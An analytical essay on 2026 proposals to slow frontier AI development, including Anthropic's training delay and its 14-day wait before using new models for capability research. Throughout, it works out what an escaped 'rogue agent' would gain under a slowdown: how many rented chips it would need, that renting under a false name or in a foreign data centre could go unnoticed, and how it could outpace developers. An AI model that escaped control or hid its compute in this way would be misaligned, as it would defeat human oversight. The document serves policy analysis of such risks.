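Anthropic was thinking about rival companies, but its reasoning also applies to rogue agents. If only one developer pauses, an agent that escapes from it can overtake that developer and still be far behind the others. If every developer slows down, the agreement that solves the problem of competition also lowers the level of capability an agent needs to overtake them all.

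Amodei proposed a common slowdown in his September essay, which links to a July 2026 open letter on pacing the frontier. He wanted companies to improve capabilities more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. First, each company would give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment work.

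The earlier model gives a rough idea of what a rogue agent would gain. Suppose the agreement holds each pipeline to a fraction v of the speed it could otherwise reach, and the pipeline bears no other tax. An agent outside the agreement is then faster if

s > v^(1/p).

| Speed allowed by the agreement | Resource share the agent needs if p = 0.2 | If p = 0.5 | If p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3% | 25% | 50% |
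| A third | 0.4% | 11% | 33% |
| A tenth | 0.001% | 1% | 10% |

As v falls towards zero, the slowdown becomes a ceiling, which an agent with any resources at all will pass if it can keep improving. A slowdown therefore works only as long as nobody outside it can get many chips, and the deeper it is, the fewer chips an outsider needs. With p at 0.5, an agent would need about 22,000 chips to keep pace with a 200,000-chip developer held to a third of its speed, and renting them would cost about $390 million a year. If the agreement held the developer to a tenth of its speed, the agent would need only 2,000 chips, at $35 million a year, and a cloud company would find a customer of that size much harder to notice.

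But a slowdown works against a rogue agent that relies on copying the pipeline's advances, because there are fewer to copy. The agent then has to do its own research, which it is badly equipped to do.

Amodei's proposals for denying chips to outsiders are aimed at China. He supports restricting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and better protecting models against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Export controls wouldn't stop a rogue agent from renting chips in Virginia under a false name. To prevent that, cloud companies would have to know who rents large numbers of chips and what runs on them. A government outside the agreement could also host the agent in its own data centres.

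In September the two most important governments were unwilling to slow down. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

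Companies may also mean different things by slowing down. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit only their release, and it would give safety researchers no more time before the next model existed.

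### What has happened since October

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he announced that Anthropic had slowed down without waiting for an agreement. It had delayed the start of its next model's initial training by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei described the delay as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

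If all of Anthropic's progress had stopped for six weeks, and capability doubles every four months, the company would have given up a lead of about 27 per cent. The real figure is lower because smaller-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow. These moves slow its other research for as long as the staff stay there.

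Outsiders can't check the delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Evaluators inside the companies could solve this problem, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators still don't have all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

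After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. If the company judges the model safe for internal use, its security and safety researchers can use it immediately. This puts a little of Drexler's idea into practice, because the company can use each new model for defence before using it for capability research. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

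The older model keeps working during the wait, so the developer loses only the extra speed the new one would have brought. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, the developer would lose about 2.3 days of progress in a 14-day wait and 15 days in a 90-day wait. A rogue copy of the new model would gain almost nothing by skipping the 14-day wait.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He supposes for the sake of argument that AI would need six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total a year to a year and a half. That is about the time Amodei hoped in September to gain, though older models' work during the waits would reduce the actual delay.

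The rule could slow developers much more if AI took over the research completely. If each generation had to build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait only four. Amodei intends the wait as a speed limit. An agent not subject to the rule would therefore have most to gain when self-improvement was fastest. To benefit, it would still need enough chips to train a new generation in less time than the developers spend waiting.
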